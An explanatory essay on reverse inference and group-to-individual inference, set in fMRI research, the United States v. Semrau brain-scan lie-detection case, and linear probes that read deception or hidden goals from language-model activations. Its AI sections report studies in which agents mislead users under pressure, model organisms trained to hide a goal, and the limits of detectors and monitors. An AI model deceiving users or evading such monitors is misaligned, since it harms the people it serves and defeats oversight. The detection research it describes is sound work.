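# Judging one person or one AI model from internal signals: reverse inference and group-to-individual inference

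## What it means to judge one individual from internal signals

Reverse inference is reasoning from observed internal activity, such as a pattern on a brain scan, back to the mental state or behaviour that supposedly produced it. Group-to-individual inference (G2i) is reasoning from a finding about a population to a conclusion about one member of it. Both ideas come from work on humans, and both come up as objections when a party to a court case offers a brain scan as evidence about a defendant. The objections are that activity in a brain region does not show which mental state produced it, and that a correlation across a group of volunteers is not a diagnosis of the defendant.

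Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text, now draw similar conclusions. They record numbers from inside a model while it works and conclude that an answer was deceptive, or that the model has a hidden aim. It is unclear whether the old objections apply to models, partly because models permit experiments that can't be done on people. An engineer can run the same model a thousand times on the same text, change one of its internal numbers and see what happens, or train a copy to keep a secret the engineer knows and test whether a detector finds it.

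### What the scanner and the software record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, the body sends them more oxygenated blood than they use, and the scanner detects the resulting change in the blood's magnetic properties. According to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025), a whole-brain scan typically has a resolution of about 3 millimetres and produces a new image every two or three seconds, and the blood response peaks roughly five seconds after the neural activity begins. Each reading therefore combines the activity of a very large number of neurons and blurs it over time.

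The signal is also relative. Experimenters alternate many times between two conditions, such as thirty seconds of looking at faces and thirty seconds of looking at houses, and subtract the signal in one from the signal in the other. Jones and colleagues want the conditions to differ only in the process of interest, and they advise against using rest as the comparison because a resting person is still thinking about something. Analysts then usually average over subjects as well, so the result is a group image and not a map of each person, as *Novel imaging technologies for genetic diagnoses in the inborn errors of metabolism* notes. The link between the blood signal and neural activity is also unsettled. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports places where the blood signal and oxygen consumption move in opposite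 directions, though how much of this is physiology and how much is noise in the oxygen estimates remains contested.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Software can copy these numbers exactly, whereas fMRI infers neural activity from changes in blood flow. The analyst also doesn't need to average over trials or subjects to get a clean reading. But the numbers have no labels. A value of 3.7 in position 812 has no more obvious meaning than a bright spot in the left frontal lobe on a brain scan, and in both cases the analyst has to compare conditions to find out what the signal is associated with.

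### From the signal back to the state

Forward inference runs from a known mental state or task to the internal activity it produces, as when researchers have people read and see which brain regions respond. (Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, uses the term more narrowly, for choosing between rival theories of the mind by whether two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity.) Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning in the other direction, called reverse inference. This reasoning concludes that people in an experiment engaged in process X because area Z was active, and area Z had been active in other experiments when people engaged in process X. In one of his examples, researchers saw more activity in the striatum, a region they associated with reward,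 when rats suckled pups than when rats were given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

Reverse inference has the form of a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, gives an example. Suppose brain region Z becomes active whenever a person feels fear. It does not follow that a person whose region Z is active feels fear. An experiment could show that the sound of a laughing child also activates Z, even though fear always does. The inference from activity to fear would be deductively valid only if Z were active when, and only when, people felt fear. Few regions are close to that selective, and some respond in a great many tasks.

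Poldrack does not conclude that reverse inference is worthless. An invalid deduction can still be decent evidence, in the way that clouds are evidence of rain, and he adds that behaviour has the same limits as brain data. A long pause before an answer may come from lying or from trying to remember. The question is how much a signal should move one's belief, and for that there is Bayes' rule:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

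Here P(signal | state) is the detector's sensitivity, the share of cases with the state that it flags. P(signal | no state) is its false positive rate, the share of cases without the state that it flags. P(state) is the base rate, the share of all examined cases in which the state is present. The left-hand side, called the detector's positive predictive value, is the quantity a judge or safety engineer wants. A signal is selective to the extent that it appears when the state is present and not otherwise.

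Take a hypothetical detector of lies with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and let it examine 100,000 statements.

| Base rate | Lies | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 999 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | about 91% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01). Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor, and Poldrack cites a convention that counts any factor above 10 as strong evidence. So a flag is very strong evidence in both rows, but more than nine in ten flags in the upper row are still wrong, because honest statements far outnumber lies there.

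The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the base rate. Poldrack stresses that the base rate varies with what the person was doing in the scanner, and that other evidence can raise it. If response times already suggest an emotional conflict, weaker evidence from a brain signal associated with emotion is enough to support the same conclusion. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, recommend combining scans with behaviour, questionnaires and pooled results from earlier studies, largely for this reason. In a courtroom, the base rate would be the probability before the scan that the defendant was lying, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on it.

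### From the group to the member

Suppose that a brain measure averages half a standard deviation higher in people with some trait than in people without it. With a thousand people in each group, this difference would be about eleven times its standard error, so the groups would clearly differ on average. Yet if the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, nearly a third of the people without the trait score above the average of those who have it. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one with the trait has the higher score only 64% of the time. Scanning another ten thousand people would make the estimated averages more precise, but it would not change either of these percentages.

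Group-to-individual inference is a separate problem from reverse inference, and a signal can support one but not the other. Suppose that in nearly everyone, a brain region responds to almost nothing but fear. Inferring fear from its activity is then sound for people in general, but not for the rare person in whom the region also responds to loud noise, perhaps because of an old injury. The group data cannot show whether a particular defendant is such a person.

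Now imagine a driver whom researchers have scanned every day for a year. On nine out of ten occasions when a certain signal rose past a certain level, she made a mistake within the minute. The signal is well calibrated for her and no group comes into it. But whether it reflects tiredness, boredom or anger is anyone's guess, and an expert who testified that it showed recklessness would be making a reverse inference with nothing behind it. (Legal scholars have a related pair of terms: framework evidence describes a general finding, and diagnostic evidence places a particular individual under it.)

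### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading a state from activations. In the standard form that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe, it is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. The probe multiplies each number h by a learned weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

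score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

The weights come from labelled examples. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes one way to train a deception probe. The researcher cuts the last few words off short factual statements and precedes each with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The model processes both versions, and the researcher records its activations on the last five tokens at a single layer. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best separate the "honest" activations from the "deceptive" ones. To score a real answer, the probe scores every token outside the model's reasoning and takes the mean.

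Like the faces-and-houses subtraction, the probe can pick up anything that differs between the two sets of examples. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to deceive, a probe that detects the instruction may separate the sets as well as one that detects deceit. Examples of uninstructed deception would help, but they are scarce. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when only one to ten positive examples exist, training on those plus many negatives works better on average than using equal numbers of each.

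To turn a probe's score into a verdict, somebody has to choose the threshold above which the probe flags an answer. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to a stock set of everyday instructions. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The brain measure with the 64% figure above has an AUROC of 0.64.

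A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold someone would want to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a cabinet or clearing out an inbox, under pressures such as an order from an apparent authority. Another AI system judged whether the agents' reports misled the user. A probe for outright false claims, tested on 37 runs that contained them and 295 that did not, reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 7 of the 37 runs, compared with 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A few honest cases with very high scores barely change the AUROC, but a strict threshold has to be above nearly all of their scores, and most of the dishonest cases then fall below it too. The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while the detection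 rate is measured per run. Runs last 16 turns on average, so if errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would falsely flag about 15% of honest runs.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a respectable AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of the detector's alerts were correct, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, 0.4% of alerts were correct. The false positive rate also varied with the choice of innocent cases. The detector flagged 11.8% of plainly benign runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive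 cases and the accuracy on negative ones, doesn't depend on the base rate either. For the hypothetical lie detector, it is 97% in both rows of the table.

### One response, one model, or one model among many

With a human defendant it is clear who the individual is, but with AI "the individual" can refer to a single response, and the question is then whether the model lied in that answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim their probes at knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They count the model as believing a statement is false if any of three conditions holds: something earlier in the conversation clearly contradicts the statement, the model gives the opposite answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact it now denies.

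The individual can also be a trained model, and the question might be whether it has a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. Both deny having the same goal, but only one is lying, so nobody could tell which from the words alone. Cooney and colleagues describe the kind of claim a safety argument would need, which is that "model M does not believe it has goal G", with a probability of at least 95%. Evidence for such a claim usually pools many responses, which raises the chance of a false alarm. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) studies the chance that a system for screening people flags at least one innocent person, and the same calculation applies to a model's answers. If a probe has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it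 will flag at least one of 100 honest answers 63% of the time, so judging a model dishonest on its single worst answer would misjudge most honest models.

Finally, the individual can be one model within a population of models, which is the closest parallel to the group-to-individual problem in court. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models and found that accuracy on instructed lies rose with model capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 depending on the detector. With correlations of that size, a given model can still fall well off the trend. They also trained new probes for each model. Zhang and colleagues instead replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model, so their signal comes from a reader of the transcript and not from the agent being judged.

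Base rates also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, and their AI judge found deception in about 10% of the runs on which it reached a decision. Someone who knew only that pooled rate and used the hypothetical detector from the table would expect about 92% of its flags to be right. Using each model's own rate, the rough estimate is 68% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had a rate of 2.15%, and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a rate of 24.84%. The judge found no deception in 472 runs of Claude Opus 5, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Even at 0.6%, fewer than four in ten flags would be right. These estimates assume that the detector works equally well on every model. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because they come from tasks designed to put agents under pressure.

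## Broca's area and language: how much one brain activation reveals

Broca's area is a patch of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists have long associated with language. When it becomes active in an experiment on another topic, researchers may infer that the participants were using language. In a 2006 paper, Poldrack estimated how reliable that inference is by counting how often the region had become active in earlier experiments of all kinds.

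### From counts to a probability

The counts came from BrainMap, a database of published brain-imaging results. In September 2005 it held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. Each comparison subtracts one condition from another, as in the faces-and-houses example. Its entry lists the brain areas where activity rose and the kind of mental process the experimenters were studying.

Poldrack centred a cube 20 millimetres wide on a point that an earlier study had found active both when people processed the sounds of words and when they processed their meanings. He then counted the language and non-language comparisons in the database, and how many of each had activity inside the cube.

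| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, compared with 95 for the hypothetical lie detector discussed earlier. Activity in the cube therefore slightly more than doubles the odds that language was involved. If the odds were even beforehand (a prior of 0.5), they become 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence under the convention Poldrack cites.

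A prior of 0.5 is also generous. Poldrack points out that researchers usually resort to reverse inference when their task does not directly manipulate the process in question, which makes the prior lower. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability of language only to 0.20. The prior can also be taken from BrainMap itself, where 27% of comparisons concerned language. The probability is then 166 out of 365, or 45%, so a randomly chosen BrainMap comparison with activity in the cube is still more likely not to have concerned language.

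The main reason for this is that the region is not very selective, since 199 activations of the cube came from experiments on other things. The low hit rate of 19% matters less. If only 0.2% of the other comparisons had activated the cube, the Bayes factor would have been about 95, even though most language experiments would still not have activated it. Doubling every number in the table would not change the Bayes factor.

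### The size of the region and the choice of database

Poldrack repeated the calculation with cubes of different widths around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, 2.4 for 12 millimetres, 2.3 for 20 and 1.7 for 40. With an even prior, the posterior probability falls from about 0.82 to 0.63 as the cube widens. A larger region includes more tissue with other functions, so more unrelated experiments activate some part of it.

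Researchers often equate Broca's area with a fold of the frontal lobe whose volume, in a standard atlas, is about that of a cube 28 millimetres wide. A region of that size around Poldrack's point would presumably have a factor between 1.7 and 2.3, so activation there would support a weaker inference than in his main example. However, a smaller region makes the estimate less certain, because fewer reported activations fall inside it. A 4-millimetre cube is also barely wider than the 3-millimetre resolution of a typical scan.

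The database matters just as much. The 8.5% figure is an average over the non-language experiments that BrainMap happened to contain. If the realistic alternatives in a new study are tasks that activate the region 15% of the time, the Bayes factor drops to about 1.3. If they activate it only 2% of the time, the factor rises to nearly 10. Poldrack listed bias in the selection of database entries as an open question.

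He was more worried about BrainMap's categories. The database divided language into five parts, such as syntax and speech, but had a single heading for reasoning. The codes also describe what an experiment was about, but participants may do other things. Someone in a memory experiment may silently repeat a list of words, and the comparison would still count the experiment as "not language". Such errors could make the region look less selective for language than it is.

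Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, found the same confusion of tasks with mental processes throughout the field. More than 1,800 papers in PubMed used the phrase "working memory task" in their title or abstract, as if the task were known to isolate working memory. Ninety-nine abstracts applied the label to the N-back task, although other researchers had seriously questioned whether the N-back measures working memory.

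### Narrower questions

One reply to Poldrack is that his table covers too many kinds of task. A researcher who scans people while they read doesn't need to know what Broca's area does during music or pain. The psychologist Florian Hutzler argued that the probability should be calculated for the task at hand, using only earlier results from that task. This can raise the posterior because the task may make the process likely to begin with, which raises the prior, and because activations from unrelated tasks drop out of the comparison. As an example of a claim that could still be justified, Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest that if a person is doing a reading task, a certain pattern of activity may imply that they are decoding written letters.

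Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis showing that reverse inference works in a limited domain, but objected that researchers seldom use it there. They usually use it in tasks where they don't know what to expect, and they rarely have earlier data from very similar tasks. This objection seems right about exploratory research, but less so about a standard test that everyone takes in the same form. Such a test could meet Hutzler's conditions, provided that the earlier studies used the same test on similar people.

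The philosopher Edouard Machery replied differently, arguing that a researcher should ask which of two rival hypotheses makes the observed activity more probable, an approach philosophers call likelihoodism. Suppose people solving a puzzle might either talk themselves through it or picture it, and the region is active in 19% of inner-speech tasks but 4% of imagery tasks (the numbers are invented). Activity then favours inner speech by nearly five to one. This ratio doesn't depend on how many other tasks activate the region, and researchers don't have to agree on a prior to use it.

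However, the result only compares inner speech with imagery. The evidence could favour inner speech by five to one even if the participants were doing mental arithmetic. Such a comparison may be enough for a psychologist choosing between two theories of a task, but a court deciding whether a defendant lied would still need a prior probability that the defendant lied and would have to consider the other explanations.

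### A larger database and the dispute over pain

Poldrack noted in 2011 that the base rates of activation needed for such calculations had been hard to obtain until recently. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni built with Poldrack and others, helped make them easier to obtain. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011) introduced it. BrainMap used codes for the type of experiment, whereas Neurosynth uses software to extract brain coordinates and frequent words from published papers. It treats a word such as "pain" as a stand-in for the process a study investigated, and estimates how much the probability of that word rises when there is activity at a given point. By 2015 it covered about 11,000 studies.

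That year it became the main evidence in a dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Pain, mental effort, conflicting responses and attention-grabbing events all tend to activate the dACC. Lieberman and Eisenberger argued in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (2015) that these findings were forward inferences, and that the reverse inference pointed specifically to pain.

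They chose eight evenly spaced points along the region and compared the terms "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). They used the Z-score, which reflects how strong the evidence is that a term and activity at a point are associated at all. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven of the eight points and "conflict" at one. The other two terms did not pass it at any point. The highest score for "pain" in the region was 11.98, while "executive", the highest-scoring of the other three, did not exceed 6.67 anywhere in the brain. Among all the psychological terms in Neurosynth, "pain" had the highest score at six of the eight points.

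Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, replied that the Z-score was the wrong measure to use. A Z-score depends on the amount of evidence as well as the size of the effect, and there are many pain studies. He compared the argument to claiming that only antidepressants work against depression because a drug trial with 3,000 patients had a smaller p-value than a therapy trial with 100. When terms are ranked by Neurosynth's probabilities instead, "pain" often no longer comes first. At one point in the region, the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another, they were "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" (both 79%), with "pain" further down.

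Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided these probabilities because they are inflated for terms with few studies. Yarkoni agreed that such estimates are unreliable but thought the remedy was to wait for more data. He also compared terms directly and found that pain activated the dACC more often than emotion or touch did, but he found no clear difference between pain and fear, salience or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. These comparisons used only a few hundred studies each, so they could easily have missed real differences. They are better evidence that the original claim was too confident than that its opposite is true.

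Yarkoni also suspected that the data exaggerate the link with pain. Researchers can easily cause strong pain in a scanner, whereas experiments on emotion often rely on pictures that are only mildly upsetting. Even if the region played the same role in pain and emotion, pain studies would activate it more often, and a bigger database would have the same bias.

The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Yarkoni accepted that parts of the dACC respond preferentially in pain studies, and he conceded Lieberman and Eisenberger's point that his 2011 paper had put the dACC label in the wrong place. But he rejected the inference from "more often with pain than with some other things" to "selective for pain". After Lieberman and Eisenberger defended their paper on Lieberman's blog, he replied again in *Still not selective* (2015).

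Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, replied separately in a letter titled *Pain in the ACC?*. Neurosynth contained 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of one of the seven supposedly pain-selective points. Members of Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of 240 of those studies and sorted them by topic. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition and another 20% about social or emotional processes.

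Most of the gap between this 12% and the 82% above comes from the prior. Neurosynth sets the prior for every term at 50% so that common terms don't overwhelm rare ones. A rise from 50% to 82% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.6. But only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or just under 4%, were "pain" studies, and applying a factor of 4.6 to that share gives about 15%. The match with 12% is rough because the figures refer to different points and the laboratory sorted studies by topic rather than by word. Activation in the dACC may therefore be better evidence of pain than activation in Broca's area is of language, but an analyst who guessed "pain" whenever a study in the database reported dACC activation would still usually be wrong.

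### Reading the whole pattern

Wager and colleagues recommended using information from several brain regions at once. Poldrack had suggested in 2006 that networks might be more selective than single regions, and in 2011 he turned to decoding from patterns across the whole brain. A decoder is a classifier, much like a linear probe. Researchers scan people during tasks that should involve different mental processes, train the classifier to tell the resulting patterns apart, and test it on scans held out of training. Its accuracy on those scans directly measures how well the activity predicts the state, which researchers have to guess in informal reverse inference.

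This works only for the alternatives in the experiment. As Lieberman and Eisenberger pointed out, a classifier trained on painful and painless trials might predict pain very well without showing whether the same pattern also appears during a memory task. There was also little evidence that classifiers would work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in different groups of people, according to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, because most decoding studies had achieved high accuracy by using a narrow set of stimuli or tasks. The atlas used Neurosynth data to try to overcome this limitation.

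In *What Decoding Can't Do*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf raises a more basic objection by separating two kinds of reverse inference. A predictive inference is the claim that brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental state, as a rash can be a sign of measles. A functional inference is the further claim that the activity carries out the mental process. Decoding studies tend to offer predictive evidence and then draw functional conclusions from it.

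One of his examples is a study that could decode the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain. These voxels were spread over nearly every major division of the brain, and reinforcement is probably not the function of all of them. A classifier uses any activity that helps it separate the categories, whether or not that activity is part of the process. Its weights don't reliably show which activity is part of the process either, because they depend on settings that trade accuracy against ease of interpretation. Classifiers also don't track causes, because they work equally well when the thing they predict is the cause of their input. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* makes the related statistical point that successful decoding tests a model as a whole and does not show which variables contribute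 to it.

A decoder can still predict well despite these problems, as Weiskopf says. A court might accept a lie detector that nobody can explain if researchers had tested it on similar people in similar circumstances. But when nobody knows how a detector works, it is hard to predict where it will fail. If it was detecting mental effort, for example, it would work well in a laboratory where lying is harder than telling the truth, but badly on a practised liar or an honest witness who struggles to remember.

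### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now broadly agree that activity in a brain region is poor evidence of a mental state unless someone has measured how selective the region is. It is less clear how well the improved methods work beyond the tasks and people they were tested on, and current work still criticises informal reverse inference. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise the theory that moral judgements come from two competing processes, one emotional and one deliberate. Much of the theory's early support came from a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which Poldrack used in 2006 as an example of how behaviour can strengthen a reverse inference.

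Greene's participants judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train, or to pull a lever that diverts the train towards one person. Both actions kill one person to save five. The "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge, produced more activity in regions that researchers associated with emotion at the time, while the "impersonal" ones produced more in regions associated with working memory. Participants were also slow to approve of the personal actions, which the researchers took as a sign of overcoming an emotional reaction.

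Quinlan and Cohen call this evidence circular because the researchers had classified the dilemmas as emotional or unemotional beforehand. They add that the scans distinguished between types of dilemma but not between answers. There was no imaging evidence that people who chose to act used different brain regions from those who refused, so the scans could not show which process had produced a given answer.

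The response times may also add less evidence than Poldrack supposed. He and Yarkoni later pointed out that the fMRI signal builds up over time, so a region looks more active whenever it works for longer. Slow answers and strong activity can therefore have the same cause, and an analyst who counts them as two independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

Some writing on the law and ethics of brain data sets a stricter requirement than Poldrack's. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* treats an inference from brain activity to anxiety as valid only if the pattern is specific to anxiety. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out even a signal with a Bayes factor of 95.

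## Brain-scan lie detection: United States v. Semrau

A brain-scan lie detector depends on both kinds of inference. The examiner infers lying from brain activity and assumes that an accuracy measured on other people holds for the person in the scanner. A federal court in Tennessee examined such a test in 2010, when Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of fraud, offered his brain scans as evidence that he was telling the truth.

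### The charges and the three scans

Semrau owned two companies that supplied psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. The companies billed Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, using a numerical code for each type of service. The psychiatrists circled a code on a log sheet, but Semrau's staff often billed a different one that paid more. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Jane Stranch (2012) gives an example from Mississippi. On 1 July 2003, Medicare's payment there for the code the psychiatrists were circling fell from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of the companies began billing under a code that paid $45.

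Prosecutors charged Semrau with sixty counts of health care fraud and twelve of money laundering. Some of the charges alleged that he had billed separately for AIMS tests, which check for involuntary movements, when they were part of a routine visit. To convict him of fraud, prosecutors had to prove he intended to defraud. Semrau said the billing codes were confusing and he had followed advice from CIGNA, the insurer that processed the Tennessee claims.

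In late 2009 Semrau's lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a Massachusetts company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify at no charge, and later acknowledged that he and Cephos could profit if courts accepted the method. Nobody told the prosecutors about the test.

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham described the procedure in the *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee. Laken and the lawyer wrote questions about the charges, such as whether Semrau had used the higher code to cheat Medicare. They mixed these with neutral questions ("Do you like to swim?") that provided a baseline and others that only filled time. For each question about the charges, a display instructed Semrau to lie or to tell the truth.

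| Scan | Subject of the questions | Laken's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009, first | Billing codes | Not deceptive |
| 30 December 2009, second | AIMS tests | Deceptive |
| 12 January 2010 | AIMS tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Laken blamed the failed scan on fatigue. Semrau had started at about six in the morning and had struggled to read the long questions, so Laken ran the repeat scan in the evening. He concluded that Semrau's brain "indicates he is telling the truth" on both subjects. But Semrau had also reported some fatigue after the first scan, and Laken conceded that this might have made that scan, which Semrau passed, inaccurate too.

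At a hearing in May 2010, the prosecutor asked Laken whether Semrau had answered one of the questions truthfully. "I don't know," Laken said, and he gave the same reply about every other question on the charges. He could say only that Semrau had been truthful "overall", and he accepted that Semrau might have lied in some answers. He also couldn't say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. He suggested that one lie might be enough to fail, citing a man who had failed a test of about twenty questions written by his partner and then admitted lying on one of them. But Laken didn't know whether the man had lied on others.

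Laken also agreed that the scans could show only whether Semrau believed his answers on the day of the test, not what he had been thinking when he billed Medicare six to eight years earlier.

### Why the courts excluded the evidence

Pham recommended excluding Laken's testimony, and the district court agreed, so the jury never heard about the scans. The jury convicted Semrau of three counts of health care fraud and acquitted him of almost everything else, including all the AIMS charges. He received eighteen months in prison. In September 2012, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld both the conviction and the exclusion of the scans.

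Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Judges usually consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Pham accepted that researchers had tested the method in laboratories and published the results in peer-reviewed journals, but he and the appeals court upheld several kinds of objection to the evidence.

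| Ground for exclusion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Laken could not say whether any particular answer was truthful | The meaning of the signal |
| Nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory | Applying laboratory results to Semrau |
| Semrau was 63, but the studies had tested people aged 18 to 50 | Applying laboratory results to Semrau |
| Laken repeated a failed scan, which none of his cited studies had done | Applying laboratory results to Semrau |
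| There were no established standards for real cases | Applying laboratory results to Semrau |
| Scientists did not accept the method for real-world use | Both |
| Prosecutors could not submit questions or observe, and Semrau risked nothing | Fairness of the procedure |
| The test served only to support Semrau's credibility, and could confuse jurors | The role of the jury |

Most of the reasoning under Rule 702 therefore concerned group-to-individual inference. The judges spent less time on whether the brain activity indicated lying at all. Pham did quote, under the heading of error rates, an article by three of Laken's research collaborators that addresses this problem. They wrote that researchers had told participants when to lie in every study so far, and that lying on instruction "may resemble compliance with a cognitive task more than independent, volitional deception". They also wrote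 that fMRI was not ready for real-world lie detection.

Stranch doubted that anyone could measure a real-world error rate, because only Semrau knew whether he had lied. Examiners can't count a test's mistakes unless they have another way to find out the truth. Pham agreed that it would be hard to study people facing prison, but he thought researchers could address many of the other gaps. He also said that a future court might admit the method without a real-world error rate.

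An "overall" verdict on Semrau's truthfulness would be a problem even if the method were very accurate, because the jury had to decide dozens of separate charges. Stranch pointed out that he could be truthful in general and still be guilty of a few of them. Even a correct finding that most of his answers were honest would not have helped the jury decide the three counts on which it convicted him.

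The objection that Semrau risked nothing is harder to assess. Laken testified that nobody would have released an unfavourable result. If a defendant takes only one scan, his lawyer's willingness to hide a failure doesn't change the meaning of a pass, unless the stakes affect his brain activity. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* provides some evidence that they do. Its participants committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner, believing at some times that a lie detector was on and at others that it was off. Activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus rose during lies only when they believed it was on. Someone who knows that he can withhold a bad result may therefore respond differently from someone who can't.

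Other courts also refused such tests. In 2010, a New York court excluded Laken's testimony in a civil case, reasoning that judging a witness's credibility was the jury's job. A month before the Semrau appeal ended, Maryland judge Eric Johnson excluded an fMRI lie detection test from Gary Smith's murder trial because the method lacked general scientific acceptance, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*, by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a comment published by Stanford Law School, called the Semrau ruling right, at least on what was then known.

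### The 6% figure

Laken had another reason for discounting the failed scan. His report stated that when a person claims to be telling the truth, a "deceptive" result is accurate only 6% of the time, which would mean that 94% of the people who fail are honest. Peter Imrey, a biostatistician who testified for the government, called the claim mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect.

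The 6% was a specificity, the share of truthful people who pass, but Laken mistakenly presented it as a positive predictive value, the share of failures that come from liars. If only 6% of truthful people pass, the false positive rate is 94%. Even if every liar fails, a failure has a Bayes factor of only 1.06 (1 divided by 0.94), which raises an even prior to about 52%. The failed scan was therefore very weak evidence of lying, though that didn't make it evidence of honesty.

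It is also unclear what the 6% described. Pham's report linked it to Semrau's score, while Stranch gave it as the share of truthful people whom a 2009 study had identified correctly. She also cited Laken's testimony that the method wrongly labels truthful people as liars 60 to 70% of the time. *More on Semrau* (2012), a forensic science blog post, credits the court with recognising that a test needs two error rates but says the opinion doesn't make clear which rate applied to what.

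How to interpret the two passes depends heavily on how often truthful people pass a scan. Laken used a figure of 6% to excuse the failed scan. At that rate, if errors on different scans are independent, an honest person would pass at least two scans out of three only about 1% of the time, so the two passes would be very surprising if Semrau were honest. If truthful people pass 35% of the time, the chance is about 28%.

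A pass could still be strong evidence if liars almost never pass. Laken's report described the third scan's result as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". But if 35% of truthful people and 5% of liars pass, the Bayes factor in favour of honesty is 7. If 14% of liars pass, it falls to 2.5. A small study can't distinguish between these possibilities, because even if all 20 liars in a study failed, the true pass rate among liars could be as high as about 14%.

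Repeating the test makes a pass even weaker evidence of honesty. If a liar has a 10% chance of passing each scan, three independent attempts give about a 27% chance of passing at least once. Stranch made the same objection in general terms when she wrote that a large false positive problem could justify retesting anyone until they passed.

### Experiments in which people lie on instruction

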